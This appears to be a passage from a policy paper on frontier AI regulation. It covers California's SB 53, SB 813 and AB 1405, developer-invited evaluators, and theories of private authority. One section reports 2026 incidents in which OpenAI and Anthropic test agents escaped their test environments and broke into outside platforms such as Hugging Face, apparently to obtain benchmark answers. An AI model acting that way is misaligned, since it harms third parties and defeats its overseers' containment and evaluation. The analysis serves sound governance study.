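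The example also shows that SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less. Because A has made a stricter promise, it can break the law in more ways than B, so a cautious lawyer might well advise A to copy B's threshold.

Now suppose that A raises its threshold to 70 percent before releasing its model, so the model no longer needs filters. A change that exempts a finished model from its main safeguard is surely material, so A must publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A doesn't need anyone's approval or have to give advance notice. The statute sets no standard for the justification, so A might only have to write that it now considers 50 percent too cautious.

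However, A cannot lie about its reasons. A large developer faces the same penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If A publicly cited new research while its internal emails showed that it wanted to meet a launch date, the attorney general would have a plausible case. The change also would not excuse an earlier breach of A's framework, such as releasing the model without filters while the threshold was still 50 percent.

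SB 53 does not specify whether a new threshold takes effect when the developer adopts it or when the developer publishes it. A could argue that it may adopt the 70 percent threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The attorney general could reply that A must follow the framework on its website. Such a gap would be harder to hide because the report due on the day of release must summarize the assessments A carried out under its framework.

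### How the state would find out about a breach

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. Before suing, the attorney general has to learn that a developer broke its framework, and SB 53 provides only a few sources of that information.

Most of the required reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The public cannot obtain these documents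 under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about incidents.

Employees are probably a better source of information about broken promises. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation to the attorney general, and the law bars their employer from punishing them or using a contract to stop them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Legislators removed this protection for contractors when they narrowed the bill.

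*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify what they claim. This is a fair account of the plan, but the statute provides more for trust than for verification, since it gives no agency the power to enter a developer's offices, run its own tests or order an audit. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and a later state law on private verifiers may do some of this.

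Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further, concluding that SB 53 merely provides "disclosure of intentions". This is too harsh on the duty to comply, because companies can be fined for abandoning their stated intentions, which makes them closer to promises. But the criticism is fair for a company like Developer B, which promised little.

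### The stronger versions that California rejected

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have kept more power with the state than SB 53 does. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set auditing standards and update by regulation which models the law covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

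SB 53 itself became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly committee listed the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns, including these:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
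| Changing who is covered | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Models below the computing threshold | Some covered | Not covered |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Anthropic had less to lose than a company without a framework, since it was already doing much of what the law would require. Most of the cuts in the table removed something a principal normally wants when it delegates a task, such as a way to check the work or a penalty large enough to matter.

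### Enforced self-regulation or recognition

SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation. The state requires each large developer to write a framework that binds only that developer. The law sets the subjects the framework must cover and the procedure to follow, but leaves the thresholds to the developer. The developer can amend its framework, and the attorney general can punish a breach, though nobody has to approve the text.

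One could also argue that California simply recognized rules that companies had already written. Anthropic published its framework two years before Newsom signed the law, and legislators knew that other developers had frameworks too. The ten subjects cover much of what METR found in the companies' documents.

Recognition gives effect to a particular private rule, but SB 53 doesn't adopt any company's framework. If every developer had withdrawn its framework the day before the law took effect, a law that recognized existing frameworks would have had nothing to recognize, while SB 53 would still have required every large developer to write a new one. Anthropic's separate compliance framework also shows that California did not turn even the oldest company framework into law.

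SB 53 also contains a recognition clause. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document then counts as complying with the state's rules on incidents, and violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standards. The legislators could have written a similar clause for a private standard on thresholds. Instead, they only required developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which gives a private standard some influence, but following one does not count as compliance.

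California took from the companies the idea that a developer should have a framework with thresholds. Anthropic and METR spread that idea without any state giving them authority to do so. The legislature now requires developers to have a framework, and that duty would remain even if Anthropic and METR both changed their minds.

New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups the three states' laws together as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues write that California's SB 53 inspired the other two. On the five questions, the clearest difference is who can revoke the duty. Each legislature can repeal only its own law, so a developer that persuaded California to drop its framework requirement would still be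 subject to the laws in New York and Illinois.

AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason for a state not to write a 50 percent threshold into a statute, where it could be out of date within months, but a weaker reason for having nobody outside the company review the threshold, since a reviewer could work as quickly as the company.

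### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the benchmark they were taking, according to a hearing paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also left test environments and entered other organizations' systems. By November, models had escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents, according to the California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

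This is close to what people had in mind when they worried about losing control of AI, and two of the companies involved are among the best-known frontier developers. Yet the state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four situations:

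- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

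OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or hurt. The agents entered another company's platform, which is different from someone stealing OpenAI's weights. The harm was presumably far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The clause on deception comes closest, because it requires no injury. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but a test that agents try to cheat on was not necessarily designed for that purpose. Still, an agent can leave a test environment through a security hole without deceiving anyone. The incident must also demonstrate a higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does, when deciding whether to file a report.

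Legislators partly created this gap. The Assembly committee's list of late changes includes limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. That spares the state reports of every minor malfunction, but it also removes the most useful warnings, which come before anyone is hurt. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the original draft. The state's review in November recommended wider incident reporting. Signatories to the EU's Code, by comparison, have promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt.

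The state may still be able to punish the incidents despite the gap in reporting. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Whether the state can punish an escape depends on how the company worded that framework. If OpenAI's framework promised that agents under test would have no route to the internet, for example, the attorney general could treat the escape as a breach of that promise. If it promised only to take reasonable care, a case would be much harder to win.

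### Models below the computing threshold

SB 53 has a more basic problem if training the most capable models no longer takes 10^26 operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan, who credits rapid progress in algorithms.

California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error, toward its threshold. Whether these models also fall below that threshold depends on whether Anthropic's figure includes it. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that it does.

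Developers often build a new version by training an older model further, and SB 53 adds up the computing used in all the rounds of training. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later puts it through two more rounds of 2.5 × 10^25 each. No single round reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the final version is a frontier model. Whether some Claude models cross the threshold might depend on whether Anthropic counts only the latest round or all of them.

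Anthropic probably remains covered. It said "most" of its models, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that its largest ones used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duties apply to frontier models, and a model below the threshold is not one. Anthropic could release such a model without the report SB 53 requires for frontier models, and its legal framework would not have to cover it. If the model escaped Anthropic's control and injured someone, SB 53 would encourage the company to report it but not require it to.

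A company can still apply its framework to every model, and doing so may be simpler. Including models that the law does not require it to cover is voluntary, as it was before California passed the law.

The problem is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. The same commenter guesses that methods new in 2026 gave roughly a threefold gain. If so, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations now takes 10^26. The statute requires *more than* 10^26, so a model with the same abilities would fall just outside it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover that model, but two more gains of that size would remove nearly all of that margin.

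California could lower its threshold to 10^25 as well. The revenue test would limit the burden on small companies by still exempting them from having a framework, though they would have to publish basic reports and report incidents. Legislators could also restore the bill's coverage of models below the threshold, which they cut. A more ambitious change would be to define frontier models by what they can do. Kaplan, writing about limits on AI development rather than about SB 53, proposes combining measures of a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new AI, with independent evaluators inside the labs.

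Such measures would track danger more closely than computing power does, but they fit badly with the criteria SB 53 sets for the Department of Technology's advice on the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature would have to pass another law to make them.

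## Private verifiers licensed by the state

California's legislators cut the requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. They returned to auditing a year later with two laws, both dated 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law.

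State licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs) fits the definition of delegated authority better than any other arrangement for frontier AI. A state agency will choose the IVOs before they start work, using published terms, and can later revoke their licenses. But it gives them little authority, because no developer has to use them.

### What SB 813 grants

The state's Government Operations Agency will designate the IVOs. Designation differs slightly from an ordinary license because a body without it may still assess a model's risks for anyone who asks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

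Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, so the IVOs will largely write their own standards. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two IVOs could test whether the same model helps with biological weapons, reach opposite conclusions and both keep their licenses.

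A developer gains little legal protection by hiring an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that the developer was audited under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could hear about a clean audit and still find against the developer. The clause also covers audits with bad results, so an injured person might use one to show that the developer ignored a warning.

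The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on six grounds: not following appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include passing a model that later causes a disaster, though the agency could perhaps treat that as a sign of incompetence.

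Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls his law, SB 813, a voluntary framework and the first of its kind in the nation. But WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the agency had designated no independent verification organizations (IVOs) by December 2026. Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws.

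### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

From 1 January 2029, anyone in California who wants to offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first join the register. This includes IVOs that also sell such audits. Joining looks easy, since an auditor mainly has to supply information about its business, its certifications and the standards it applies (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

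The rules for the audits themselves are stricter. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, so private standard-setters will write much of the content of these rules. Licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence rules by following their own professional standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A private association wrote that code for accountants in general, so accepting it here is close to strong recognition within a scheme of delegation.

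If someone reports a registered auditor for misconduct, the agency may investigate. Any violation is grounds for removal and for referral to the attorney general, but the agency must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. For accountants in good standing, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to buy an audit. California now requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots under a separate law that WilmerHale describes, but it has no such requirement for frontier models.

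### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 went through several versions. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves summaries of them, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the version that reached it in July 2026.

| Subject | 2025 version | July 2026 version, as amended | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the private bodies | The attorney general, for three years at a time | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a state commission's criteria | The Government Operations Agency |
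| Who writes the standards | Each private body, under a plan that meets state minimums | The commission, in two tiers | Each private body proposes its own methods |
| What a developer gains in court | A presumption that it took reasonable care | Relevant evidence | Relevant evidence |

The presumption in the 2025 version would have protected developers much more than the enacted clause does. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

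The July version gave the state a larger role. Its commission would have published a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for developers that wanted to show they did more. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a commission of seven people could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. This was a fair point about the commission's size, and the committee's analysis suggested adding staff or using working groups. The enacted law includes working groups but has no commission and does not require the state to publish its own safety standards.

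### Regulatory markets and certified developers

The idea of licensed private regulators for AI owes a good deal to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who developed it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. As Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains, governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and so leave the job to industry. Companies then end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. She calls her alternative a regulatory market:

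1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which turn the outcome into tests and requirements.
3. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and can switch between them.
4. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government.
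5. The government checks whether the regulators' methods achieve the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licenses of those that fail.

Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in better and cheaper tests, though few such tests exist yet. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, has some of the same features. It would require large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year to check their compliance, and a federal center could revoke the IVO's license.

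In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) names the work of Hadfield and Clark as a major inspiration but makes participation voluntary. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that write standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for damages when other people misuse its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

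Ball reasons that a general-purpose model resembles a phone network or an electricity grid. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks judges and juries would set unpredictable standards if victims of misuse could sue AI developers. The protection from lawsuits would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. If agents escaped during testing and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026, the victims could still sue.

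### The danger of lenient verifiers

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one. A verifier that passes models others would reject may gain clients, and its competitors then have to relax their tests or lose business. Eventually every developer could have a certificate that gives the public very little information.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their clients, and sees this as partly a benefit because it pushes them to find less burdensome ways to reach the same outcome. Her remedy is the threat of losing the license, which would reduce a regulator's market share to zero. Licensing several regulators makes this threat believable, because the government can close one and developers can still use another. Rivals also have a reason to expose a regulator that misleads the government.

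This remedy works only if the government can recognize a lenient regulator. With driverless cars it could compare accident rates, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the models that a strict regulator passes have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and those that a lenient one passes have a 2 percent chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record (0.99^5) and the lenient one has a 90 percent chance (0.98^5), so their records will probably look the same.

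Officials would therefore have to judge the tests, which requires some of the expertise they hoped to get by delegating. Hadfield concedes that the scheme depends on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. She thinks this would be easier than regulating developers directly, because there would be fewer regulators to oversee and the government could demand whatever data it needed as a condition of their licenses.

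Ball relies more on the developers. If the government revokes a lax verifier's license, all of its clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so a careful developer has good reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. Ball also suggests making verifiers' staff sell their stock in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on staff.

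He calls revocation a blunt instrument and says officials should therefore use it only for serious misconduct. Its bluntness might also make them too reluctant to use it. If two verifiers served nearly all frontier developers, revoking one verifier's license would expose perhaps half of those developers to lawsuits over their users' actions, and a government might well prefer to issue a warning.

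SB 813 contains neither remedy in a strong form. The state sets no outcome for judging an IVO, and a developer whose IVO loses its designation has little legal protection to lose. California relies mainly on conflict-of-interest rules. An IVO may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on its findings. This rules out bonuses for good results, but an IVO will still know that it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

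The equivalent rules in AB 1405 became weaker in one respect. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit.

The agency may also find it hard to notice when an IVO is lenient. Each IVO must send the agency an annual report on its standards, methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to include any audit results.

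Leniency is less of a worry while the system stays voluntary. A developer that doesn't need a certificate will probably pay for one only if it impresses customers, and a bank that buys AI services may want to know that the checks were real. Ball thinks reputation could matter more to developers than an ordinary fine. This favors strict verifiers if customers can tell them from lenient ones.

### Evaluators with no state grant

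Developers have brought in evaluators of their own choosing. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord was a promise to a government and gave the evaluators no authority of their own.

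The companies pick the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work there, and also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic requires evaluators to own no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace.

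A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

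Anthropic and OpenAI can both redact what evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. These rights give evaluators a little influence over the companies, since readers can at least see how much is missing.

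Evaluators are in the weakest position when a company wants to remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that Anthropic can, at its discretion, revoke any authority METR has over it. This was before Anthropic announced the arrangement in October, and a contract can make an early exit awkward. But no California or federal law obliges Anthropic to keep METR, and the pilots at OpenAI will expire unless OpenAI renews them.

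Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. AB 1405 bars an auditor with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. METR might not have to meet that standard even after 2029, because the register covers audits of controls for legal compliance, whereas METR mainly assesses how dangerous models are.

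### The five questions applied to both kinds of verifier

| Question | IVO under SB 813 | Evaluator that a developer invites |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The IVO proposes its methods; the state sets the conditions for designation | The evaluator and the developer agree on the scope and terms |
| Whom do they bind? | The IVO, and a developer only if it signs a contract | The evaluator and the developer |
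| Did a state grant the task? | Yes, before the IVO starts work | No |
| What did the state fix? | Rules on independence, payment and annual reports | Nothing specific to the evaluator's work |
| Who holds the powers? | The agency designates and removes; the developer hires and can switch | The developer invites, redacts and can decline to renew |

An independent verification organization (IVO) holds authority delegated from the state, though a developer can ignore it. METR's authority is entrepreneurial to the extent that developers accept its methods and publishing terms. In both cases, the developer decides which organization gets access and can look for a more agreeable one next time.

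In November, the Governor of California released a report whose proposals would reduce that freedom. The report, on which Hadfield and other experts advised, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. If legislators adopt both recommendations, developers will have to submit to a verifier, and the state will have its own standards for judging whether that verifier is too lenient.

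## Why this mix of rules appeared

The five questions give these answers for the AI rules described so far:

| Instrument | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | The state's grant | What the state fixed | Who holds the powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, such as Anthropic's | Each company | That company | None | Nothing | The company |
| White House, Seoul and New Delhi commitments | Probably governments and companies together | Companies that sign, but not legally | None, only an invitation | Topics, and at Seoul a deadline | Each company; no state can punish a breach |
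| Chinese industry commitments | An alliance with close ties to a ministry | Companies that sign, but not legally | None in the text | Unclear, given those ties | Each company sets its own risk baselines |
| EU Code of Practice | Experts whom the Commission appointed | Signatories | Yes, before drafting | Legal duties and subjects | The Commission can replace it; signatories can leave |
| Frameworks under the EU Code | Each signatory | That signatory | A duty that comes with signing | Most of the procedure, through the Code | The company amends; the Commission punishes breaches of the AI Act |
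| EU harmonised standards (none yet for frontier models) | Private standards bodies | Those who choose to follow | Yes, by formal request | Subject and deadline | The Commission can reject a standard or end its legal effect |
| Frameworks under SB 53 | Each large developer | That developer | A legal duty to write | Ten subjects and some procedure | The developer amends; the attorney general sues |
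| Verifiers under SB 813 | Each verifier proposes its methods | The verifier, and developers that hire it | Yes, before work starts | Independence, payment and reports | A state agency designates and removes |
| Auditors under AB 1405 | The state, relying heavily on industry standards | Registered auditors | Yes, by registration | Independence and conduct | A state agency removes |
| Evaluators that developers invite | Evaluator and developer, by contract | Both | None | Nothing specific | The developer invites, redacts and can decline to renew |
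| The NSA's request on cryptography | The NSA | Companies that agree | None; the agency acts for itself | Which research to pause | The NSA asks; companies can refuse at some risk |

Every grant in the table comes from the EU or California. No group of countries has used a treaty to give a private body the job of writing or checking frontier safety rules. Green's theory of private authority predicts roughly this pattern.

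### What companies and states want from private rules

In her 2010 article on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, Green explained private authority in terms of supply and demand. Demand explains why private authority appears, because a private rule-maker offers its followers something that governments can't or won't provide. Supply explains whether that authority is delegated or entrepreneurial.

She lists four benefits that followers may want:

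- **Lower costs.** A ready-made rule saves everyone the work of designing one. The official who ran the EPA's Climate Leaders program told Green that, given the effort of building a measurement scheme from scratch, "it just made sense" to use the Protocol.
- **Early advantage.** Companies that adopt a rule before it becomes law have more time to prepare, and may influence what the law says.
- **Reputation.** Following a respected rule makes a company look responsible.
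- **Credible promises.** A company can bind itself to an outside expert who will say whether it kept its word.

All four require private actors to already have expertise when the demand arises. Expertise alone is not enough, but without it private authority is unlikely unless states decide to create it. States want some of the same things from delegation. Green and Colgan (2013), in *Protecting Sovereignty, Protecting the Planet*, conclude from a century of international environmental law that states delegate to save costs and to make their commitments credible.

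Frontier developers have the expertise, and METR's template makes a first framework easier to write. Credible promises are harder to make. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol offered its users the other three benefits, and it mostly solved a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from using the same method. Once most companies count emissions one way, a company has little reason to count them differently.

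Holding back a dangerous model is a different problem. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each value the outcome at 3 if both hold back and at 1 if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by going ahead, whether the other holds back (5 rather than 3) or goes ahead (1 rather than 0), so both go ahead and end up with 1. Green expects a private authority to help with this kind of problem by making promises credible. The developers would have to bind themselves to someone else, but under the company frameworks they keep nearly all the powers themselves.

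This may be why the structure of the frameworks spread much further than conditions for halting development. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its general promise to pause because its competitors might not stop.

Büthe (2010), in *Private Regulation in the Global Economy*, distinguishes between those who call for private rules, those who write them and those who are supposed to follow them. A simple supply-and-demand model can conflate these groups. Two nonprofits ran the drafting of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and most of those who followed it were companies. A frontier developer writes and follows its own framework, so it has little reason to write a stricter rule than it wants to obey.

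### When authority is delegated and when it is entrepreneurial

On the supply side, Green (2010) argues that entrepreneurial authority is favored when the most powerful states want different things and the issue has no strong "focal institution", meaning a central body that would be the obvious choice for the task. Both conditions held for company emissions accounting in the late 1990s.

The opposite two conditions predict delegation: states want similar things, and they have a central institution that can choose and supervise a private agent. Green's book likewise explains the form private authority takes mainly by state preferences and existing institutions. Cases that meet only one of these conditions are harder to predict.

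The evidence from treaties supports the theory's claim about institutions better than its claim about preferences. For her 2018 study, Green took a random sample of multilateral environmental agreements from 1902 to 2002 and recorded which policy functions they gave to non-state actors. A random sample includes the many treaties that delegated nothing, which a selection of interesting cases would tend to miss. She found that delegation to non-state actors was rare but had grown over time. It was more likely in treaties that were complex, dealt with managing nature or had a secretariat. The theory predicts the link with secretariats, although a complex treaty may simply have both a secretariat and more work to delegate.

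Green and Colgan found that states were more likely to delegate when their preferences differed, which is the opposite of what the theory seems to predict. The finding and the theory may be compatible, because Green and Colgan mainly study delegation to international organizations. States that distrust each other might give a task to a neutral international body and still keep private actors out. But that is a guess, and the claim that agreement among states leads to private delegation needs better support.

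Green and Colgan also found that states readily delegated implementation and monitoring but rarely rule-making or enforcement, which required them to give up more sovereignty. In AI, governments have also kept enforcement to themselves, but they have delegated rule-making much more freely. The EU had outside experts write its Code, and California lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The shortage of expertise inside government is a likely reason.

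### When governments adopt private rules that already exist

Green's 2016 study of carbon offsets starts later in the process, when private rules already exist and governments must decide whether to use them. In 2014, 39 private offset standards operated across borders, but only three of the 41 states in the study used any of them for legal compliance.

That is 7 percent, but 28 of the 41 were EU members that shared one emissions trading system. Green says she treats the EU as a single entity when she considers compulsory programs. Counted that way, the figure rises to three out of 14, or 21 percent, though strong recognition was still unusual.

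She tested three explanations for why a government would use private standards, whether for compliance or in a voluntary program:

1. The government lacks the capacity to write its own rules.
2. The economy depends on fossil fuels, so the government wants to make cutting emissions cheaper.
3. Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) and environmentally minded companies push for it.

The results supported NGO influence as an explanation. States that used private standards had about four times as many active environmental NGOs as states that did not. The number of companies with an environmental management certificate made no clear difference. Gaps in public rules did not explain the pattern either, since most governments that used private standards also had their own. Interviews helped show how the influence worked. When Australia's government consulted people in the voluntary market, for example,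 they asked for the two private standards it later accepted.

The statistical evidence for this is fairly thin. The models that include NGOs cover at most 37 countries. In the model with every variable, the estimated effect of NGOs is about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The effect is significant in two simpler models.

Green presents the study as a challenge, at least within countries, to the view that private authority fills gaps left by governments. The study does not contradict her account of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, because that account is about how a private rule began. Organized pressure explains why a government later adopts a private rule that someone may have written to fill a gap in public rules.

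There are few cases in AI where the law strongly recognizes private standards, which limits comparison. California accepts accountants' own professional standards for some audits, but SB 53 does not make any private safety standard count as compliance. Nonprofits have been active. METR introduced the idea of a framework, and Fathom sponsored SB 813. But Anthropic supported SB 53, and there are too few laws to separate the influence of nonprofits from that of companies.

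### How well the theory fits AI

Both conditions for entrepreneurial authority hold between states. In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, Daugirdas contrasts the Trump administration's deregulatory approach with China's comprehensive national rules. Abroad, China promotes an approach that leaves each country ample room to set its own policies. The EU has its own binding law. No international body has the power to set capability thresholds, and the nearest thing to a central institution is a series of summits whose hosts choose the agenda. As the theory predicts, private actors wrote the rules that cross borders.

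However, disagreement between states can't be the whole reason. Most of the leading developers are American, so in 2023 the US government could have regulated them without waiting for China or the EU. It asked them for promises instead, probably more because of American politics than because there was no international agreement. The climate case was different in this respect, because the companies that needed a common method were spread over many countries.

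The Seoul commitments also fit the theory poorly. The governments were too divided to agree on a threshold, but they still organized the companies and gave them a deadline. This orchestration falls between the two types of private authority in Green's model, delegated and entrepreneurial.

Inside the EU or California, one set of lawmakers can assign a task and punish failure, so delegation should be easier. The EU fits this expectation well. Its legislators had agreed on the duties in the AI Act, and the AI Office could organize the drafting and supervise the results. California's legislators could also have delegated in 2025, but they required each developer to write its own rules.

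The theory can explain this, since Newsom's veto of the 2024 bill had left California without an equivalent of the AI Office. But the EU and California differ in many other ways. For example, California is home to many of the companies it regulates, and they could object to a strict law more effectively there than in Brussels. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

SB 813 is harder to explain because California delegated authority in 2026 without a strong institution in place. It relied on a general government agency that still has to write the criteria for choosing verifiers. The lack of a strong institution may help explain why the law gives verifiers so little authority over developers.

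Counting more laws would do little to test the theory, because the cases are not independent. New York and Illinois followed California, and many of the same companies appear in almost every row of the table. A more informative test would come if governments set up an international body that could supervise AI developers. The theory predicts a shift toward delegation in that case. It would look much weaker if the major powers supported the body and cross-border rules still rested on companies' own promises.

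### Companies writing early to shape the law

A less flattering explanation is that developers wrote rules because they expected regulation and wanted to influence it. This explanation only requires companies to think that a law is coming, whereas Green's account of supply requires governments to be deadlocked.

Green's own evidence includes an example of this motive. A participant from Ford told her that the company knew carbon regulation was coming and believed that acting early could reduce its exposure before its competitors and help it shape rules that might become binding. She counts this as one form of early advantage, so the explanation partly takes one element of her theory and gives it more weight.

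The AI record gives some support to the idea that developers adopted voluntary rules to influence later law. Anthropic hoped its policy might inform legislation, and the companies that signed the White House commitments knew that binding rules might follow. SB 53 then let companies set their own thresholds, which is roughly what a developer trying to influence the law would have wanted.

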